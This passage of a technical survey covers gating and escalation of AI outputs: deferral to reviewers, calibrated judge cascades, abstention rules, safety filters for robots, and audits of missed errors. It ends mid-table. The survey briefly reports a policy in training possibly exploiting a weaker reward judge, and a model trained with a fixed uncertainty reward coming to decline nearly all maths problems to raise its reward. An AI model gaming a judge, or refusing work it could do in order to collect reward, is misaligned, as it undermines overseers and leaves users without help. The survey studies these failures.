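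The remaining difference has several likely causes. Xu and colleagues' reward model had seen only a few thousand comparisons, so unfamiliarity, which SNGP measures, probably explains many of its errors. GPT-5 is a general-purpose judge, and many of its failures came from giving close responses the same score. The tests also weigh errors differently. Every RM-Bench pair counts equally, so a gate only has to find errors that the stronger judge can correct. In Landesberg's test, some errors matter much more than others, and a good gate has to find those.

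Random routing is a strong baseline in both studies, and Landesberg derives a limit on how far any router can beat it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the expected gain across cases, as far as the router can predict it, and $b$ is the share of cases sent, the advantage over random routing is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{b(1-b)}.$$

A router with no information about the gain has $\sigma=0$ and cannot beat random routing. In Landesberg's data, the margin and the average score of the four responses together explained only about 3% of the variation in gain. Routing on both still captured 18% of the available improvement at a budget of 25%, because low average scores helped identify prompts where a better choice would matter. Landesberg considers random allocation good enough for low-stakes uses.

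### Learning when to defer

The best case to refer is one where the reviewer would do better than the model, which may not be a case where the model is unsure. Learning to defer trains a system to find such cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use recorded decisions by an expert to train two functions. A classifier $h$ makes predictions, and a rejector $r$ decides whether to use them ($r=0$) or pass the case on ($r=1$). If $y$ is the correct label and $m$ the expert's decision, the error rate of the whole system is

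$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0,\ h(x)\ne y\}+\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1,\ m\ne y\}\big].$$

The system's errors include the expert's mistakes as well as the classifier's. The best rejector defers when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. This is Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule with no penalty for deferring.

Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs of responses and an accountant can review 100 of them.

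| Type of pair | Number | Reward model right | Accountant right | Errors removed by 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 100 | 60% | 62% | 2 |
| Tax advice | 100 | 85% | 99% | 14 |
| Routine questions | 800 | 98% | 97% | −1 |

The reward model alone makes 71 errors. An uncertainty gate would send the accountant the poems, where the reward model is least reliable, and leave 69 errors. Sending the tax questions instead would leave 57. Sending all 1,000 pairs would leave 63, because the accountant is slightly worse than the reward model on routine questions. Reviewing only the tax questions, a tenth of the pairs, therefore leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything, much as the combined system beat both the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 on chat.

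An error count changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient methods can't minimise it. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that extends cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it with enough data and a flexible enough model gives the best combined system. Practical models are less flexible, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with a restricted class of models, minimising losses of this kind can fail to find a perfect combination of classifier and rejector even when the class contains one. According to Muric and Minton, later work showed that finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general, even with linear models.

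The method also requires data on where the reviewer is strong. A developer can easily collect a stronger judge's verdicts on a few thousand sample cases, but human reviewers are scarcer and change more often. If an accountant is replaced by a reviewer who knows poetry, a rule fitted to the accountant would still send tax questions to the replacement. Unless the developer has recent records of each reviewer's decisions, a simple uncertainty gate may be safer.

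### Two thresholds and diminishing returns

Muric and Minton's rule is to review the cases whose probability $p$ of belonging to a category is nearest 0.5. This amounts to setting two thresholds on $p$. The system rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person.

The benefit shrinks as the band widens. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the automatic decisions are wrong 25% of the time. Reviewing the middle share $s$ of cases leaves an error rate of

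$$0.25\,(1-s)^2.$$

Reviewing the most uncertain 10% of cases lowers the error rate by 4.75 points, from 25% to 20.25%. Increasing review from 40% to 50% of cases removes 2.75 points, and reviewing the last 10% removes only 0.25. Muric and Minton also found that additional review helped less and less in simulations with probabilities mostly near 0 or 1. A little review raised precision, the share of accepted cases that belong, very quickly, while recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, rose more slowly.

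The band of probabilities sent for review should be symmetrical around 0.5 only if both kinds of error matter equally. Suppose a review costs \$2, a wrong acceptance \$100 and a wrong rejection \$20, and let $p$ be the probability that the output is correct. Automatic acceptance costs $100(1-p)$ dollars on average, so it is cheaper than a review when $p$ is above 0.98. Automatic rejection costs $20p$ dollars on average, so it is cheaper when $p$ is below 0.10. Everything between 0.10 and 0.98 should go to a person.

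These calculations assume accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time would increase errors on cases where the automatic decision is wrong only 3% of the time.

### Escalation with a limit on errors

A developer can set an acceptable error rate and let it determine how many cases to escalate, rather than fixing the number of reviews. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that compare two responses. A cheap judge compares each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains and leaves the pair for people.

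To set the thresholds, they use about 500 comparisons with human labels. Suppose a judge accepts $n$ of these at some threshold and disagrees with the human label on $k$. The observed error rate, $k/n$, might be low by luck, so the method calculates an upper limit:

$$R^+=\max\{R:\ P(\text{Binomial}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}.$$

With 10 errors in 200 accepted comparisons and $\delta=0.1$, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper limit on the true error rate is about 7.6%. The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it until the upper limit would exceed the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accepted judgments agree with people at least as often as the developer asked. This guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

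The method estimates the judge's confidence by simulating annotators. It prompts the same model up to five times, each time with examples of preferences from different people, and averages the answers. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all old models now, over 1,000 random splits of the data. On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted judgments. GPT-4 with a threshold set only from the observed error rate accepted 60.9% of pairs but met the target in just 54.4% of splits. Using an upper limit on the error rate therefore made the system meet its target much more reliably.

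The cascade's cost depends on the number of simulated annotators per judge. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less and accepted 60.9% of pairs.

Passing the remaining pairs to a person may also help less than hoped. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per pair and found that, on average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on accepted pairs and 81.5% on rejected ones. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority on nearly a fifth of the escalated pairs. Some of that uncertainty is inherent in the pairs, and establishing the majority view would take several reviewers for each one.

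### Later methods and the limits of the guarantee

*SCOPE*, which asks the judge about each pair in both orders, uses a less demanding rule. For a target error rate $\alpha$, it picks the loosest threshold at which the accepted calibration cases satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}}(\text{error}_i-\alpha)\le-1,$$

where $\text{error}_i$ is 1 for a wrong judgment and 0 for a right one. With $\alpha=0.1$, 100 accepted cases may include 9 errors. The upper limit that Jung and colleagues use would be about 14% for the same cases, so their method would reject that threshold. The more permissive rule gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may exceed the target.

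At a 10% error limit on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, *SCOPE* accepted 24.6% of judgments from a 7-billion-parameter judge and 54.3% from a 70-billion-parameter one. Its uncertainty score separated right from wrong judgments better than simulated annotators did, using two calls per pair instead of five. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to a two-threshold rule. The rule accepts the first response if a signed score is above $\lambda$, the second if it is below $-\lambda$, and otherwise abstains.

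Escalation can also give the same judge more information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. If a model is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, then abstains if it is still too uncertain to meet a second threshold. On a set of real search questions with a 20% error limit, one 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 7% of cases without searching and 82% with it. With a 5% limit, it accepted almost none. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and many of those end in abstention under the second threshold.

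The guarantee holds for any one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, which can favour pairs that look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also give a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried. In the main experiments the average error rate stayed within the limit anyway, including when they repeated their searches three months later and got largely different pages. A language model with access to the reference answers labelled the cases, so the measured error rates also depend on its accuracy.

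All of these methods limit the average error rate among accepted judgments. A judge that gets 45 of 900 routine cases and 50 of 100 legal cases wrong meets a 10% limit, because it makes 95 errors in 1,000 cases. To limit the error rate on legal cases specifically, a developer would need a separate calibration set for them.

Training is a harder setting because the policy keeps producing new kinds of response. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time on answers from others. But those chatbots had not learned to exploit the judges in the cascade. A policy in training might find responses that the weaker judge overrates with high confidence, and the cascade would accept those judgments without consulting a stronger model. The developer could recalibrate using new human labels on the policy's current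 responses, but collecting them would use up part of the review budget.

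## Refusing or stopping only on uncertain inputs

A system can still refuse when no better judge is available. A gate that decides when to refuse needs some way to compare how bad a refusal would be with how bad a mistake would be.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs $d$. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than refusing when

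$$1-p<d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-d.$$

This is Chow's rule, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces it to two papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. With $d=0.2$, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% confident. Suppose it is 95% confident on 70 questions and 60% confident on another 30. The expected loss is 15.5 if it answers them all, 20 if it refuses them all, and 9.5 if it refuses only the 30. With $d=0.5$ it should answer everything, because even the doubtful answers are more than 50% likely to be right.

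Lonkar's rule for reviewing invoices has the same form, where $d$ covers the cost of a review and of the errors that remain after it. The value of $d$ can also vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a system could answer urgent questions at a lower confidence threshold.

The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $d=0.2$, the system answers whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Errors near the cutoff matter more, since a model that reports 85% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer questions it should refuse. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

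### Risk–coverage curves

A developer who can't put a number on $d$ can instead look at the trade-off between errors and refusals. The system answers only the inputs it is most confident about, and the developer plots the error rate among them (the risk) against the share of inputs answered (the coverage). In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the risk is 4.8% at full coverage and 2% at 90% coverage, after the system refuses the 100 uncertain cases. If the system can't tell which of the remaining 900 are more likely to be wrong, the curve is flat below 90% coverage, and further refusals don't lower the risk.

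The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower area means better ranking. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict when an ensemble of medical-image classifiers is wrong. Across 12 datasets, refusing inputs based on this network's predictions lowered the area by 68.2% on average compared with using a confidence threshold.

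A clinic uses only one point on the curve, however, and the gains there were less impressive. On one set of brain scans, the area fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043, but at the chosen thresholds the network was 95.4% accurate while refusing 7.4% of scans, and the ordinary threshold was 94.8% accurate while refusing 4.6%. The target was 99% accuracy with 5% refused. With five-member ensembles, the network reached 99% accuracy on three of the six datasets with detailed results.

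The source of the improvement is also unclear. The network's two inputs are the confidence and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the confidence determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information.

### Setting the threshold

To limit the error rate, a developer can choose the threshold on held-out data with known answers, using the same kind of upper limit as Jung and colleagues. If the system accepts $n$ held-out cases and makes no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

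$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 30 error-free cases the limit is 9.5%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Strict limits therefore need a lot of labelled data, particularly if the system refuses most cases.

Like Jung and colleagues' guarantee, this limit holds only for new inputs from the same distribution. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the old threshold may accept far more errors than the limit allows. The developer would have to label new scans to find out, because confidence alone may not show the change.

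### Training a language model to express uncertainty

Developers can train a language model to decline by itself instead of adding a threshold afterwards. The obvious method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount $r_u$ between 0 and 1 for a response that expresses uncertainty. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so declining earns more reward when $p<r_u$. This is Chow's rule with $d=1-r_u$.

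Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, studied how this reward works with GRPO, which compares each response with the average of its group. If $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses to a question, the average reward is $P_r+r_uP_u$. Training discourages the uncertain responses when

$$\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}>r_u.$$

Suppose $r_u=0.8$ and a group of eight has six right responses, one wrong and one uncertain. The average reward is 0.85, so training makes the uncertain response less likely. If instead one response is right, five are wrong and two are uncertain, the average is 0.325. Each uncertain response is then 0.475 above average, and their total of 0.95 is more than the 0.675 for the one right response.

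Zeng and colleagues present this as a bias in training. But Chow's rule prescribes the same inequality when applied to the model's success rate on each question, so a fixed reward can still go wrong if its level doesn't suit the model.

They tested two models with 8 billion parameters, using rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. Llama-3.1 initially solved about 19% of the maths test problems. With a reward of 0.5 or more, it came to express uncertainty on nearly 100% of the training problems. This raised its reward, because declining earned at least 0.5 and trying earned much less, but the model also stopped attempting problems it might have learned to solve.

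Qwen3, by contrast, initially solved 75% of the problems. Its share of uncertain responses stayed near zero during maths training, even though the reward should have encouraged it to decline problems it usually got wrong. It probably expressed uncertainty too rarely for training to reinforce that behaviour.

UCPO, the proposed remedy, compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives uncertain responses the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

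$$\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u)-w\,\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u,$$

with $w=1$ by default. The multiplier is large when wrong answers are common and shrinks as uncertain responses become more common. It doesn't follow Chow's rule. For a question where six-sevenths of the answers are right, it stays positive until about a quarter of the responses are uncertain, whereas Chow's rule would have the model either always answer or always decline.

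The table shows Llama's results on five sets of maths problems. The last column follows from the two scores that Zeng and colleagues report.

| Training | Accuracy when it answered | Share of all problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for uncertainty | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 24.9% | 5.6% |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| UCPO | 28.5% | 19.0% |

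UCPO solved almost as many problems here as ordinary training did, and it cut wrong answers from about 80% of problems to 42%. The trade-off was less favourable on two sets of general multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers fell from 51% to 17% but right answers also fell from 49% to 36%. Under Chow's costs, that is an improvement only if a refusal counts as less than about 0.71 of an error. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, as Zeng and colleagues suggest.

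UCPO still requires the developer to choose how cautious the model should be. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 made Llama answer more of the general questions but lowered its accuracy on those it answered from 58.6% to 54.5%. Unlike $d$, $w$ can't be read directly as a penalty, so a developer would have to find a suitable value by trial and error. The tests used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how well a model declines questions that have no answer, the subject of a 2025 benchmark called AbstentionBench.

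### Asking a mentor for help

The problem is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because one bad action may be irreversible. The agent therefore can't try unfamiliar actions to learn which are disastrous. One solution is to let it ask a mentor, usually a person, who shows it what to do.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across them. A parameter controls how many models the agent considers. If an unfamiliar lever is worth 10 in one model and −100 in another, while the mentor's usual method is worth 3 in both, the agent values the lever at −100 and defers to the mentor.

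Their theorem covers any event within a chosen limit on computational complexity. For any small probability $\delta$, a pessimistic enough agent will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never take an action that immediately causes such an event for the first time, so only the mentor can do so. Nobody needs to list the bad events in advance, but the agent also avoids good things that have never happened. In a forum post with the same title, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform the mentor. Cohen was unsure how useful the agent would be.

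Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning over world models. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Low average risk is not enough over many steps, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely.

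The key assumption, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there. The extra risk can be at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets which action is safe in each one independently, so help in one section is no use in another.

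Suppose there are a million sections, 100 million steps and 100,000 requests for help, with $L=1$. The agent never asks for help in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in those about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in four million, but 45 million of them leave the agent with about a one in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The second result is positive and assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the nearest past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far away, the algorithm asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random occasionally to improve its predictions. It makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's policy, and the distance limit ensures that those mistakes are nearly harmless. As $T$ grows, both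 the share of steps on which it asks for help and the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in environments where actions can have irreversible effects. The agent never observes the reward, so a faulty reward signal can't mislead it. It learns only from the mentor and is guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor, who may be mediocre.

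The number of requests grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require help on about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs to measure distances between situations perfectly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem. Starting with existing data might greatly reduce the need for help.

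### A safety filter for robots

A safety filter lets any policy control a robot but overrides actions it predicts will lead to failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for robots that rely on cameras. The filter uses a world model that compresses the images into a short description $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes $z$.

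A second network gives each latent state a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the robot has already failed. The filter then learns a value

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state after action $a$. The value is the smallest margin on the safest available path. If the margins along that path are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.9, the value is −0.1. An ordinary sum of rewards would let the good steps make up for the failure. When the value after a proposed action would be too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

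The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its data. In one test, a simulated car drove into a danger zone that never appeared in training, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore count very uncertain transitions as failures too. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, after removing the randomness that each one predicts. Because the value accounts for future failures, the filter can steer the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

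The uncertainty threshold comes from held-out trajectories. Each trajectory has an uncertainty level that 95% of its steps stay below, and the threshold is chosen so that about 95% of these levels fall below it. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that at most 5% of its steps will be flagged. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but not the number of dangerous steps the filter misses.

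In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a policy trained by trial and error and on one trained with LOMPO, which learns from fixed image data and, like MOPO, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

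| Policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trial and error | Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trial and error | Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Trial and error, harder version | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Trial and error, harder version | Known failures only | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Trial and error, harder version | Known failures and uncertainty | 64% | 22% | 14% |
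| Uncertainty penalty | None | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| Uncertainty penalty | Known failures and uncertainty | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Uncertainty penalty, harder version | None | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Uncertainty penalty, harder version | Known failures and uncertainty | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The penalised policy did badly without the filter, especially in the harder version. A high enough expected reward can outweigh LOMPO's penalty, as with MOPO, but it can't outweigh the filter. However, Seo and colleagues report only one penalty weight, and the filter learned from labelled failures as well as uncertainty. The trial-and-error rows show more clearly what the uncertainty gate adds, because the filter for known failures is a baseline. In the harder version, the gate cut failures from 49% to 22%.

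The penalty was still useful, because without it the policy trained on fixed data failed to do anything meaningful. A penalty during training and a filter during use can therefore complement each other.

Seo and colleagues had a real robot replay 50 sequences of actions that had made a Jenga tower collapse. With the uncertainty-aware filter, 8% of the replays still ended in failure, compared with 82% with the filter that considered only known failures. The filter for known failures used a stricter safety margin in this test, so the difference in margins didn't favour the uncertainty-aware filter.

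### The costs of refusing and stopping

The most obvious drawback is lost usefulness. In the easier block task, the filter overrode 60% of the penalised policy's actions, and a third of the attempts ran out of time. In the same task, a version of the filter that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty cut the trial-and-error policy's failures slightly further, from 20% to 18%, so a developer who looked only at failures would have preferred it. But it left 28% of attempts unfinished and succeeded less often than the policy with no filter.

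A model can also refuse some groups of people more often than others. Suppose 900 users of a medical chatbot write in a dialect that is common in its training data and 100 write in a rare one. If the chatbot refuses 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, the overall refusal rate is only 8.5%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes how to limit refusals separately for positive and negative cases, and a developer could set similar limits for groups of users. But lowering the confidence threshold for the rare dialect would replace some refusals with wrong answers. If the uncertainty is epistemic, collecting more data in that dialect is better because it can reduce both refusals and wrong answers.

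Some situations have no safe default. A chatbot that declines to answer usually leaves the user no worse off, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. If stopping is as bad as a wrong action, then $d=1$ and Chow's rule never selects it. Seo and colleagues' filter halts and calls for human help when even its fallback action is too uncertain. That is reasonable for a robot arm beside a stack of blocks, but a person might not be able to take over a moving car in time.

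*Safety cases for Pessimism* notes that a pessimistic agent can also become unable to act if every action has a plausible account of how it ends badly. A mentor can supply data showing that some actions have turned out well, which can rule out the more far-fetched accounts. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all where no mentor is almost always safe.

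## What is missed when few cases are flagged

A gate does nothing about the errors it fails to flag. To decide whether to trust it, a developer needs to know how many errors remain among the unflagged outputs. That number can be large even when the error rate among those outputs is low, and the developer usually can't determine it from the gate's own records.

### Capture and residual error rates

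Let $e$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong, $f$ the flagged share and $c$ the capture rate. The missed errors make up a share $e(1-c)$ of all outputs, and they all lie in the unflagged share $1-f$, so

$$\text{residual error rate}=\frac{e(1-c)}{1-f}.$$

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and 2,000 of them (2%) are wrong. A gate flags 5% of the outputs and catches 60% of the errors. Reviewers then see 1,200 errors among the 5,000 flagged outputs, and 800 errors remain among the other 95,000, an error rate of 0.84%.

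Each flagged output can account for at most one error, so the captured errors $ec$ can't exceed the flagged share $f$. Therefore

$$c\le\frac{f}{e}.$$

If the budget allows the gate to flag only 1% of these outputs, even a perfect gate misses half of the errors.

| Flagged share | Gate | Capture rate | Errors missed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Perfect | 50% | 1,000 | 1.01% |
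| 5% | Random | 5% | 1,900 | 2.00% |
| 5% | As in the example | 60% | 800 | 0.84% |
| 5% | Better ranking | 90% | 200 | 0.21% |
| 5% | Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Flagging few cases limits how many errors a gate can catch, which matters most when errors are common. Xu and colleagues' reward model was wrong on 32% of RM-Bench pairs, so a gate that sent 10.7% of the pairs to a stronger judge could catch at most a third of the errors. When errors are rare, this limit stops mattering, but the error rate among unflagged outputs becomes a poor measure of how well the gate works. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, 99.9% of unflagged outputs are correct even when the gate catches no errors.

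### Confident errors

A gate based on uncertainty misses the errors that the model makes confidently. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls these errors unknown unknowns. They typically arise because the training data differ from the cases the model handles in use. The model gives no sign of them, so finding them requires an outside source of correct answers.

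Suppose software learns to read invoices from European companies, which write the day before the month. It receives an American invoice dated 03/04 and records 3 April instead of 4 March. The print is clear and the format looks familiar, so the software assigns the date high confidence. The models in an ensemble trained on the same invoices would agree on the wrong date.

Flagging more cases is an inefficient way to catch such errors. If the gate in the first example can't rank the 95,000 unflagged outputs any better than chance, another 10,000 reviews would catch about 84 errors, whereas the first 5,000 caught 1,200. The problem can also grow during training, because a policy may drift towards errors that the gate doesn't flag.

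Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a more directed search. Their method groups cases by their features and by the model's confidence. It then checks some cases from different groups against the correct answers, concentrating on the groups where confident errors turn up while still trying others. With the invoices, a few checks on each group of suppliers might reveal the American dates, and the reviewer could then check the rest of the affected group. The method works best when the errors cluster, as they should when they come from a systematic gap in the training data.

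In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenge people to find cases that the model confidently gets wrong. People can use knowledge that the model's features leave out, such as how Americans write dates.

Neither method can measure how common confident errors are. People trying to fool a model deliberately choose cases it is likely to get wrong, so if they find 50 errors, the model may make 50 such errors a year or 50,000.

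### Selective labels

If reviewers check only flagged outputs, the developer learns the right answer only for those outputs. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the first example, the records would contain 1,200 errors from 5,000 reviews and no results for the other 95,000 outputs. A developer who assumed the unreviewed outputs were correct would calculate an overall error rate of 1.2% instead of the true 2%, and a capture rate of 100% instead of the true 60%.

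The records might even make the gate look impressive, because nearly a quarter of the flagged outputs are wrong, 12 times the overall rate. But reviewers would see the same flagged outputs if the gate were missing 8,000 errors instead of 800.

Retraining on these records tends to preserve the gap. The 5,000 corrected outputs include errors the model made when it was unsure, but none of those it made with enough confidence to avoid being flagged. Suppose retraining halves the kind of error the gate flags and leaves the rest unchanged. Recorded errors fall by 50%, from 1,200 to 600, but total errors fall by only 30%, from 2,000 to 1,400. The capture rate therefore drops from 60% to 43%, although someone looking only at the records would see only improvement.

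The problem gets worse if the developer adds the unreviewed outputs to the training data as correct examples. The model then trains on 800 wrong answers labelled as right and may become more confident in them.

### Random audits

Reviewers can also check a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how many errors remain among all of them. Picking the ones that look odd would skew the estimate.

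A small audit of the 95,000 outputs can miss hundreds of errors. If auditors check about 300 outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still 1%, which allows roughly 950 errors. With the 800 errors in the example, an audit of 300 would find none about 8% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 95 errors, takes about 3,000 samples with no errors.

Estimating the number of errors precisely takes even more work. With 300 samples, an estimate of 800 errors has a margin of error of nearly 1,000 either way. Reducing that margin to 200 would take about 7,200 samples, more than all the reviews of flagged outputs. An audit can therefore detect a badly failing gate quite easily, but it needs many reviews to tell a good gate from a slightly better one.

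Catching errors and counting them also require different divisions of the review budget. A review of a flagged output finds an error 24% of the time, while a review of an unflagged one finds an error 0.84% of the time. To catch as many errors as possible, every review should go to a flagged output. To estimate the total number of errors, the best division is Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics. It gives group $h$ a number of samples $n_h$ in proportion to the size of the group times the standard deviation within it:

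$$n_h\ \propto\ N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of outputs in the group and $p_h$ its error rate. For the flagged group this is $5{,}000\times0.427=2{,}135$, and for the unflagged group it is $95{,}000\times0.0914=8{,}681$. About 80% of the samples should therefore come from the unflagged group, because its size outweighs its low error rate. With 1,000 reviews, this division finds about 54 errors on average, while spending all of them on flagged outputs finds 240.

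If the developer already reviews every flagged output, the number of errors among them doesn't need to be estimated, and all the audit samples should come from the unflagged group. Neyman allocation also requires rough estimates of the error rates beforehand. A developer who relied on the gate's records might estimate the unflagged error rate as zero, and the formula would then assign that group no samples. To avoid this, the developer can first estimate the rate from a small random pilot sample.

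An audit of a few hundred outputs yields too few errors to retrain on, so it doesn't replace a directed search. In the example, 300 outputs contain two or three errors on average, which might still be enough to show what kind of error the gate misses and where to look for more.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have argued over this kind of audit for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands or millions. Search terms or a trained model select documents for people to read, and nobody reads the rest, which is called the null set. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the null set and count the relevant documents they find.

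Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, use a 1985 study to show why lawyers need to test their searches. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, the searches must have seemed successful. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake this kind of accuracy for completeness.

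A search can have a low elusion rate, meaning that few of the documents it left behind are relevant, and still miss most of the relevant documents. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a sample of 2,397 documents from Deal Genius's null set, the documents its searches had not returned, contained two relevant ones, or 0.08%. In a 2023 order, Favro, the official whom the court had appointed to settle the dispute, applied this rate to the full null set of 662,502 documents and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. The searches had produced only 54 documents, so they had probably missed far more relevant documents than they found.

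The estimate of 530 is very rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more documents, all relevant. None of them had been in the sample. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, so their absence shows little about whether the sample was sound, though Favro took it as a reason to doubt the test. Favro's better argument for further searching was that it would take very little work. The next search term matched only 18 documents, or 50 with attachments and related messages, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them.

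An elusion test also misses relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly marked irrelevant, because those documents aren't in the unread pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, quotes an example from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. The elusion test found no relevant documents in the discard pile, so the software reported that the process had found 100% of them. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had treated each document, and the estimate fell to 64%. The software had also learned from the reviewers' wrong decisions, so one mistake could affect which documents it showed them next.

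The article illustrates the remedy with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. The figures in the last column come from checking a random sample of each group.

| Group | Documents | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|
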